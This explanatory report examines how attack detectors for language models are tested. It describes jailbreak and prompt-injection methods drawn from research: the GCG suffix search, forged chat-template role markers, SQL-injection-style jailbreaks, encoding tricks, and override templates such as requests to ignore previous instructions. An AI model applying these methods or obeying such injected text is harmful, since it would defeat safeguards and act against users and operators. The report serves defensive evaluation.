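# Research attacks and real attacks on language models: what the gap means for testing detectors

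## What are attack detectors, and how are they tested?

An attack detector is a program that scores text entering or leaving a language model and flags text that looks like an attempt to misuse the system. Companies put detectors around chatbots and agents (models that can call tools such as a browser or a mailbox) because models trained to refuse such attempts do not always refuse them.

Two kinds of attack matter here. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the developer's or the user's. The injection is *indirect* when the text is in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from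 the US standards institute NIST, attribute the weakness to the fact that these models take in data and instructions through the same channel. They also note that a jailbreaker is the system's user, while an indirect injection comes from a third party and the user is often the victim.

### One message through a pipeline

In a deployed system, a user's request passes through a *detection pipeline*, meaning all the checks between the user and the final result. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the core of this pipeline as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The inner filter scores the prompt, and if it flags the prompt, the system blocks it or sends back a stock reply. Otherwise the model receives the prompt along with the developer's instructions, and it may still refuse. The outer filter then scores the model's output. Some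 operators also have people review logs afterwards, so that they can ban abusive accounts or fix weaknesses.

A jailbreak enters through the text the user types. Xin and colleagues count it as successful only if it gets past both filters and a separate judge finds the final output harmful.

An indirect injection reaches the model through a tool's output. The user's request to summarise the post is harmless, so the input filter correctly passes it. The model then calls the mail tool, which returns the attacker's text inside one of the emails. A filter that scores only what users type never receives that text. *RAISED* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to run Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, on every new tool response before the agent reads it. If the classifier's safety score for a response falls below 0.5, the system replaces the whole response with a notice that it has omitted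 the data. A false alarm can therefore remove an entire legitimate email.

The output filter can catch attacks whose inputs hide their purpose. CodeChameleon, one of the jailbreaks that Xin and colleagues tested, encrypts a harmful request and presents it as a programming task with the decryption code attached. In their tests of it on GPT-4o, Meta's LlamaGuard filter flagged 39% of the inputs and 85% of the outputs, and 13% of the attempts passed both checks.

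A detector that checks outputs can have a low flag rate because the jailbreak rarely worked. Another jailbreak in the same tests, DeepInception, wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. LlamaGuard flagged only 4% of GPT-4o's replies to it, but the jailbreak had worked only 5% of the time, so most replies contained little to flag. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the output stage only on jailbreak prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from the target model. On that harder set, AutoDefense, a defence that checks only outputs, caught 47.3%.

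*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of seven detectors at the input stage, notes that an injection that gets past a classifier can still fail, because the model may ignore it. Operators still have good reason to catch injections early, because a single response from an agent can delete a file or send a message, and an output filter that reads the response afterwards is too late to prevent this.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

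Most detectors produce a number. Some are small classifiers trained on labelled examples, some are general language models instructed to act as judges, and some compute a simple statistic such as perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. They differ greatly in speed. Xin and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took more than 250 times as long per sample as LlamaGuard, which matters for an agent that needs a check after every tool call.

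To turn the score into a decision, the operator picks a *threshold* and flags every input that scores above it. (In the email example, a low Prompt Guard 2 score means danger, so the operator would flag inputs that score below the threshold instead.) The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

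Xin and colleagues measured both on 417 harmful requests without jailbreaks and on 417 harmless requests about the same topics. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged (of 417) | Harmless requests flagged (of 417) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 321 | 21 | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 400 | 25 | 96% | 6% |
| o3 as a judge | 413 | 58 | 99% | 14% |
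| PromptGuard | 417 | 417 | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, has a perfect TPR because it flagged everything. Elsewhere, the paper lists it among the filters that effectively block jailbreaks at the input stage, because its detection rates were close to 100% in most of the tests. Those rates don't show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless requests, since it flagged both, and a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

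Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more attacks but also stop more honest users, and raising it does the reverse. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless messages score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair an attack with a harmless message. The attack scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a detector that scored every attack above every harmless input would get 1.

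A detector's AUROC can make it seem more useful than it would be in practice. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) reports a jailbreak detector with an AUROC of 0.81 on real conversations. With its threshold set to flag one harmless conversation in ten, the detector caught only 51% of the attacks.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights and can compute with them directly, as anyone can with an openly released model. An attacker with *black-box* access can send text and read the reply, but knows little else about the model. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between *grey-box*. Some attacks need the weights only at the start. For example, researchers can use an open model to search for an optimised suffix (a usually unreadable string appended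 to a request to make a model comply), then paste it into a closed model. A person who hides an instruction in a web page may have even less access than a black-box attacker, because the reply goes to somebody else.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their knowledge of the model. Sheta and Masoudi, for example, assume an attacker who suspects a detector is present but does not know its threshold.

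A *static* test runs the same fixed list of attacks on every detector, which makes results easy to reproduce and compare. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence and keeps revising the attack until it works or the attacker gives up. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) warn in *JailbreakBench* that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. If 5% of a static list gets through, a determined attacker who studies the filter can expect to succeed at least that often, and perhaps much more often.

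### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark for detectors needs attack prompts, harmless prompts and a scoring rule. The harmless prompts take work to choose, as JailbreakBench shows. This public benchmark and leaderboard has 100 harmful behaviours, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity that enriches its founder with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. A filter that only reacts to alarming words will wrongly flag the second request.

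Five other sets recur in this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to obey. *HarmBench* (2024) is a framework for comparing automated attacks and defences, published with results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. BIPIA collects indirect injections placed in several kinds of content that a model might process for a user. InjecAgent hides its injections in the results of an agent's tool calls. For example, a product listing might contain a request to email the user's search history to somebody. AgentDojo tests whether data returned by tools can make an agent carry out a malicious task.

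To score a jailbreak attempt, a person or a program has to decide whether the model's answer was harmful. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that matched set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed 91% of the time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that HarmBench's own trained judge has agreement comparable to GPT-4's, but it matched the experts' labels 78% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same attack because they used different judges.

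Scoring a detector is easier, since each text is labelled and the tester only checks whether the detector's flag matches the label. Researchers therefore reuse prompts from model benchmarks to test detectors. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets in this way, with about 105,000 samples in total. The malicious samples include AdvBench, BIPIA and InjecAgent, and the harmless ones include old company email from Enron. Reuse is convenient, but the data then has to measure something different. AdvBench's instructions, for instance, are blunt harmful requests with no trick in them. Flagging them shows that a detector can recognise a forbidden topic, but not whether it would recognise a disguised request.

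### What a test score can predict

Most of these sets began as demonstrations that an attack could succeed, which doesn't depend on how common the attack is outside the laboratory. Zou and colleagues say that AdvBench measures how well their own attack gets around a model's safeguards. HarmBench was designed to compare defences as well as attacks, and JailbreakBench includes five defences, so Xin and colleagues are a little harsh when they say that existing benchmarks, including these two, concentrate on how effective attacks are and often neglect defences. But neither benchmark was designed to record how often people send each kind of attack to a working product.

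For a detector, frequency matters a great deal. Its overall TPR is an average of its TPRs on each kind of attack, weighted by how common each kind is:

TPR = w₁ × TPR₁ + w₂ × TPR₂ + …

The builders of a benchmark set the weights by choosing which attacks to include. In use, the weights are the *attacker distribution*, the relative frequency of each kind of attack that a given system receives. For example, consider a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of optimised suffixes and 40% of instruction overrides, which are plain requests to drop earlier instructions and do something else. It would catch 84% of attacks on a test set with four suffixes to every override, but only 51% on a system that receives four overrides to every suffix.

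The harmless half of a test can mislead in the same way. Sheta and Masoudi scored the same 537 human-written jailbreak conversations against two sets of harmless ones. The first set was 183 chats that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on topics like cooking and travel, and the second was 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a log of real chatbot use. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 with the synthetic chats and 0.76 with the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so an operator who relied on the first test would have blocked nearly all of the real conversations. Some of the gap comes from length, because the synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, and some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates that a reader might well want flagged.

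A score on a test set therefore predicts protection only to the extent that the set resembles what the system will receive. The rest of this report examines whether the usual research sets do, which is hard to judge partly because nobody has a complete record of what systems receive. The security non-profit OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for this year's list of the top ten risks to language-model applications. Prompt injection came first, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but counts would also be low if few people attempted injections or if many victims never noticed them, and the counts cannot distinguish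 between these possibilities.

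## Where does the claim that real attackers use simple methods come from?

The claim comes from older research on fooling image classifiers, malware scanners and similar systems. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example* if its true label is unchanged and the model labeled the original correctly. Attackers usually find the change by computing a *gradient*, which gives, for each pixel, how much the model's error would grow if that pixel changed slightly. They shift the pixels in the direction that raises the error, recompute the gradient and repeat. This takes white-box access, though an attacker without it can estimate the gradient from many queries or compute it on a similar model.

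Thousands of papers followed, but it was unclear how much they had to do with crime. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) pointed out that attackers of deployed systems can use other methods. At a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022, the researcher Kathrin Grosse presented a survey in which practitioners responded to the idea of defending against such attacks by asking "Why do so?" Several attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess".

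That remark led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and four colleagues. Four of the six worked at companies. The group first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, so the group turned to companies and a contest for three case studies. Even published lists of real attacks include some by academics who were testing a product without malice, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes.

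### Facebook's spam filters

The Facebook case describes a defence, with no count of the attacks on it. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get past four layers:

- **Automation:** Is a bot or script doing this? This layer also stops attackers who would query the system repeatedly to learn how it responds.
- **Access:** Did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
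- **Activity:** Does the account behave unlike an ordinary user, for example by posting very fast?
- **Application:** Does the content itself break the rules? The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful here.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook's response also varies, since it may ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system *invisible* when its users get so little feedback. An adversarial example that fools the content classifier doesn't help the spammer get past the other three layers. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, compares attacks on machine learning to attacks on encryption, which mostly exploit the software, computers and people around the mathematics rather than the mathematics itself.

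This is a good reason to expect few gradient attacks on Facebook, but it isn't a record of what spammers did.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The phishing case does contain real attacks. A security company's detector used several image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages, for instance by recognising logos and login forms. It gave each page a phishing score and sent pages with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

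Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the authors independently inspected screenshots from this group until they had 100 that could be adversarial examples, which took 4,600 screenshots. The detector was uncertain about the rest because they were unlike anything in its training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

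The authors then recorded the tactics on the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
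| Masking | 3 |

Many of these tactics stop software from reading the company's name in an image, and phishers have used tactics like that for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) gives a similar example from another collection of real pages, a fake Facebook login with the name in capitals and a different font.

The sample is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weak evidence that they use nothing else. It leaves out every page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which is how a successful adversarial example would be classified. Reviewers looking at screenshots could also overlook a perturbation designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attacker could know for certain how a page was made. Their paper's ending is much more cautious than its title,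 allowing that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet".

A phishing page also has to fool a person. For *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 235 people some of these 100 pages, along with legitimate pages and phishing pages altered in the laboratory. Participants recognised the real evasive pages more often than a separate group of 235 recognised ordinary phishing pages. Evading the detector therefore seems to have made the phishers' pages less convincing to people.

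### A contest to evade detectors

The third case is a 2021 contest called MLSEC, whose organisers shared their logs. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the HTML of each one, without changing how the page looked, so that seven detectors all gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could see the detectors' scores but not their code. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had made.

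| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Research papers often measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries. The fourth team's attack used about 31 times as many queries as the winners', but the team had automated it and probably spent little human effort on it. Days are an imperfect measure too. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished a month before the winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, but the winners had deliberately waited to see how others did.

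The winners relied on their knowledge of HTML, which fits the claim that real attackers use expertise and guesswork. However, they said they had first planned to train a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, and changed their minds because the leader had used so few. The contest's scoring rule therefore seems to have pushed them towards working by hand. Criminals face different constraints and might choose differently.

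In an appendix, Apruzzese and colleagues add a malware case from the 2020 MLSEC competition, where the winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past that defence and every other detector by embedding each sample in another program.

### What the research papers assumed

A *threat model* describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. To find out which threat models researchers used, Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks.

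Most of these papers considered an attacker facing a single model. Nearly 80% did not reproduce any of the pipeline around the model, and only about 20% tested a system in real use. None of those real systems was invisible in the way Facebook's is. Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning. Images were used in 63% of the papers, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions.

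Defence papers mostly assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. Attack papers varied more, and their labels were inconsistent. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knew roughly the same things as another paper's "white-box" attacker. Of the papers, 27% did not mention cost. In their talk on the work, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) added that only three papers gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

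According to the survey, each paper may be sound on its own, and the gaps appear when the papers are considered together. The survey also leaves out machine-learning conferences, so it does not describe the whole field. Still, testing on real systems can change the result. Papers had reported that attacks without access to an image model's weights succeeded over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective.

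### Threat models based on cost

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that every threat model should include the costs to both attacker and defender. The system's designer estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The designer then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to get the risk, and builds a defence only if the risk justifies its cost. The paper presents this as grids of high and low values, without a formula.

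Estimates of the resources an attack needs should include people's time and expertise as well as computing and queries. The authors suggest estimating the human effort from how long the attack's code took to write, though they admit that this measure is imperfect. In a discussion they reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the optimisation behind an adversarial example takes few resources, and that the demanding part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermarks.

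Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each phishing page that gets past a detector earns $500. Blurring the logo is free and works 40% of the time, so it earns an average of $200 per page. A gradient-based tool works 90% of the time and earns $450 per page, but costs $20,000 to build. The tool earns $250 more per page, so it takes 80 pages to recover its cost, and a phisher who makes fewer pages than that earns more by blurring logos. If better detectors cut the success rate of blurring to 10% but didn't affect the tool, it would recover its cost after 50 pages.

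### How practitioners' systems compare

The resources an attacker needs depend on how much access a system gives outsiders. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They compared the answers with what published research assumed about six kinds of attack: evasion with adversarial examples, poisoning of training data, planting a hidden trigger (a backdoor), copying a model, and two ways of extracting information about its training data.

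All six were possible on some respondents' systems, but researchers had often been too generous to the attacker:

- **Weights:** Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access to the model and its inputs that a white-box evasion attack needs. Dropping the requirement for access to the model raised the figure to 34.6%.
- **Queries:** Of 11 black-box evasion attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. More often they allowed none (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 15%) or an unlimited number (about 15%).
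- **Training data:** 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of respondents got that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it.

The mismatch on queries is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries. The survey measures which attacks are possible, not which ones happen, and it relies on respondents knowing every way into their systems. Grosse and colleagues say the real exposure may be higher.

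### Do simple methods dominate only because they still work?

A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to do anything harder. So the tactics in the phishing case may reflect how weak detectors were in July 2022, and attackers might change their tactics once detectors caught the simple ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues don't really rebut this. They use much the same reasoning when they infer that phishers would choose methods that need little computation over ones that need a lot, and they accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. They argue that companies have limited budgets and should deal with likely attacks first, while researchers can reasonably go on studying attackers with perfect knowledge. When a reviewer warned against defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know about them, they replied that defences that hold against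 fully informed attackers would be better, but that defences against less informed attackers are also worth publishing. Their advice on where to start seems right, but they don't estimate how long simple methods will remain enough for attackers.

Another problem is that an attack can be complex without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker can replace the gradient in an automated search by making random changes to a file, keeping the best one and repeating. Attackers can also become more sophisticated without attacking the classifier itself. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. They report a rise in sophisticated evasion, including cloaking, or showing security scanners a different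 page from the one the victim sees.

Later work has repeated the original claim without adding evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network monitor, but it takes this from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it should not count as a second finding.

### What carries over to language models

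The argument that simple methods take less effort applies best to language models, and is probably stronger for them than for phishing. A phisher needs an image editor and some idea of what the detector looks for, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can attempt an instruction override. Plain-language attacks should therefore be common, and records of hidden instructions in web pages can help check this.

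The point about feedback applies only to some attackers. A jailbreaker sees the chatbot's reply within seconds and can try again, while someone who hides an instruction in a web page is in a position closer to that of Facebook's spammers.

Other obstacles to gradient attacks are lower for language models. Few of the companies in Grosse and colleagues' survey exposed their models, but an attacker can search for a suffix on an open language model and then try it on a closed one. The survey also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that build on another company's chatbot. A jailbreak, unlike a phishing page, doesn't have to look convincing to a person, so an unreadable suffix can still work if it gets past the filters.

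The counts do not apply to language models, because a hundred phishing pages from 2022 cannot show how often people send a chatbot an instruction override or an optimised suffix.

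## How do the attacks and filters in research datasets work?

Research datasets consist mostly of attacks that are easy to produce in bulk. Some are suffixes that a program finds by searching, some imitate the formatting that applications put around a conversation, and others insert an instruction after a stock phrase. The best-known filter against the suffixes simply measures how unlikely a text is.

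### How GCG finds a suffix

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the search method that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023 along with AdvBench. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The suffix is meant to make the model begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, as in "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for. A model that starts this way tends to produce the content it would otherwise have refused.

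In symbols, the search tries to minimise this loss, which falls as the agreeing opening becomes more probable:

L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many different answers could satisfy the same request, and targeting any one of them would tie the suffix to that request. The word "Sure" alone would be too broad a target, because a suffix could make the model say it by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

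An attacker can shift an image's pixels slightly but has to replace a token outright. With a whole vocabulary to choose from at each of 20 positions, trying every replacement would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient to narrow the choice, and each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position. This gives an estimate of how much every possible swap would lower the loss.
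2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to get the actual loss. The check is necessary because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then start again.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in that it chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. When the goal was to make Meta's Llama 2 output an exact harmful string, this small difference reduced the success rate from 57% with GCG to 3% with AutoPrompt.

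The search takes a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put it at 513,000 model evaluations for a suffix built on two models, which matches 512 trial swaps and one gradient computation per step on each model. They say GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran the published code on a single data-centre GPU and needed 50 hours for 67 requests, or about 45 minutes each.

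GCG needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. It also needs the probability of a response opening that the model did not generate, which a chat window doesn't show. The suffixes are unreadable because the loss doesn't reward readable text. At each step, the search picks the token that lowers the loss most, even if it doesn't fit the tokens beside it.

### How well the suffixes work

To make one suffix work on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also added up losses across several open models, then tested the resulting suffixes on closed models of the time. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 had complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

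In the paper that made optimised suffixes famous, one of the authors also reworded the readable part of the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. This took up to 30 seconds per request. Nearly all of the requests then worked, so a little manual rewording could add a good deal to what the search had achieved.

Results on newer models are mixed. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers to AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On requests to write harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was about 12%. They attribute the drop across models to size, but the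 three models also came from different developers and had different safety training. The search was also small, with 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth as many trial swaps as in the original attack.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a different failure, in which the suffix got two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to comply, but they answered about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness. Their answers scored below 0.05 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.28 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This is a weakness of the objective, which rewards an agreeable opening but does not constrain the rest of the answer. It is therefore misleading to count every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, a method that gave the smallest model in Tan and colleagues'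 tests a success rate of 93.3%.

### Why one suffix can work on many requests

A suffix built for a single request often works on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes on Google's small Gemma 2 model, each for one request, and attached them to 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. (A collection like this has nearly 900,000 prompts but only 1,200 different suffixes, so the number of prompts exaggerates its variety.)

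To find out why, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. Applications add a few formatting tokens after the user's text to mark where the model's turn begins. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, the attacks consistently failed. When they copied the attention outputs at these tokens from a successful attack into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

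In a successful attack, these tokens take in mostly information from the suffix and very little from the harmful request. Suffixes that dominated this input more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in one of the model's middle layers. The relationship held even among attempts that the model refused, so it is not merely a side effect of success.

The researchers then changed the dominance directly, which is better evidence than a correlation. When they rewarded dominance during the search, the average suffix's success rate on Gemma 2 rose from 11% to 21% of instructions. When they suppressed the strongest connections while the model ran, the success rate on a set of difficult attacks fell from 60% to 9%, and scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points or less. Rewarding dominance helped much less on a Qwen model, where the gain was 3.5 points. Most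 of the analysis also covers a single small model.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how suffixes transfer to new requests using the *refusal direction*, which is the model's average internal activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and measured how far each suffix pushed a prompt away from this direction. For every model except Vicuna, the size of this push was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request. For Vicuna, it was the second-best predictor, after how strongly the request itself pointed in the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

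The two findings are consistent, because a suffix that crowds out the request also removes much of what would trigger a refusal. Neither finding gives an attacker a reliable method. When Ball and colleagues rewarded the push during the search, the attack success rate on a small Llama 3.2 model rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Searching longer can make a suffix less general. Zou and colleagues saw success on closed models rise in the first half of a run and then start to fall. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes suffixes that had a high loss, and so had failed by GCG's own measure, but worked better on other requests than suffixes with a low loss. On an undefended Mistral model, a suffix from 10 steps of search, which took seconds, worked on other requests 30% of the time. The paper concludes that such general suffixes result from too little safety training and could be trained away. Its own defence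 stopped the suffixes it tested, which is encouraging evidence but doesn't rule out others.

### Attacks that imitate structure

A *syntax-based attack* relies more on formal structure, such as SQL, JSON, delimiters or imitation role markers, than on persuasion. Most chat models receive a conversation as one string. A *chat template* adds markers to the string to show where each message starts and whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. If an attacker's text contains a convincing copy of a marker, the model may treat the text after it as a message from someone else.

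*SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injections, classifies these attacks as "structural spoofing". Some use plain text, such as the label "System" or a statement that the email has ended and a trusted section is beginning. Others copy the exact markers of a particular model's template.

Developers can partly defend against forged markers by reserving special tokens for the template, so that a marker typed by a user reaches the model as several ordinary text tokens. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) notes that attackers can still use ordinary text that resembles the markers. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) measured how much the reserved tokens matter by changing only the encoding of an attack's text. Encoding forged markers as ordinary text lowered attack success on InjecAgent by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On Qwen3-8B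 the difference was only 8 points, because the model recognised the forged turn from its wording while reasoning.

That defence often has gaps. The usual setting covers only tokens that a model's configuration lists as special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, 255 had configurations that left out the markers around tool output, where an agent reads untrusted text.

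Jailbreakers can use the same idea. In *SQL Injection Jailbreak*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt an attack on databases in which text typed into a form field changes the command around it. Their prompt imitates the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then adds the beginning of a cooperative answer, so that the model treats the attacker's words as its own. GCG searches for a string that makes such an opening likely, whereas this method writes the opening into the prompt. It requires only the marker and some retries, without access to gradients or weights. Zhao and colleagues report success rates near 100% on five open models and above 85% on average on five closed ones.

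Other research attacks hide the request in an unusual format. In 2025, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues tested three of these formats and some of the published GCG suffixes on 14 models in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*. The average success rate was 46% for Base64 encoding, 45% for words drawn as ASCII art, 52% for requests split into pieces for the model to join, and 38% for the GCG suffixes. These rates overstate the harm because the researchers also counted unclear and unrelated answers as successes. The Llama models, for example, couldn't decode Base64 and gave irrelevant replies. Each rate is also based on only ten requests.

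### Templates for prompt injection

Most injections in research sets follow a few templates that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, collected and wrote as formulas. A *target task* is what the user wants, such as screening a CV, and an *injected task* is what the attacker wants, such as making the model answer "yes". The attacker adds text to the data for the target task:

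altered data = original data + separator + injected instruction + injected data

The templates differ only in the separator. The scores below show how well GPT-4 performed the injected task, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 49 pairs of tasks.

| Template | Separator | Score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | A line break or tab | 0.66 |
| Context-ignoring | A request to ignore previous instructions | 0.65 |
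| Fake completion | A made-up answer to the target task | 0.70 |
| Combined | A made-up answer, then a request to ignore previous instructions, with a line break before each | Above 0.70 |

The separator added little. An instruction with nothing in front of it already scored 0.62, and the scores couldn't have reached 1, because GPT-4 made mistakes on these tasks even when asked directly. Most of the effect therefore came from GPT-4 following an instruction wherever it appeared. Across the ten models in the study, the combined template tended to work better on larger ones, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and score, whereas GCG did worse on the larger models in Tan and colleagues' tests.

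Papers use different names for the templates. *StruQ* (2024), for example, calls the instruction override described earlier a "context-ignoring" request, and uses ten handwritten versions of it. One of the paper's "escape character" attacks inserts a long run of backspaces or carriage returns, as if to delete the developer's instructions.

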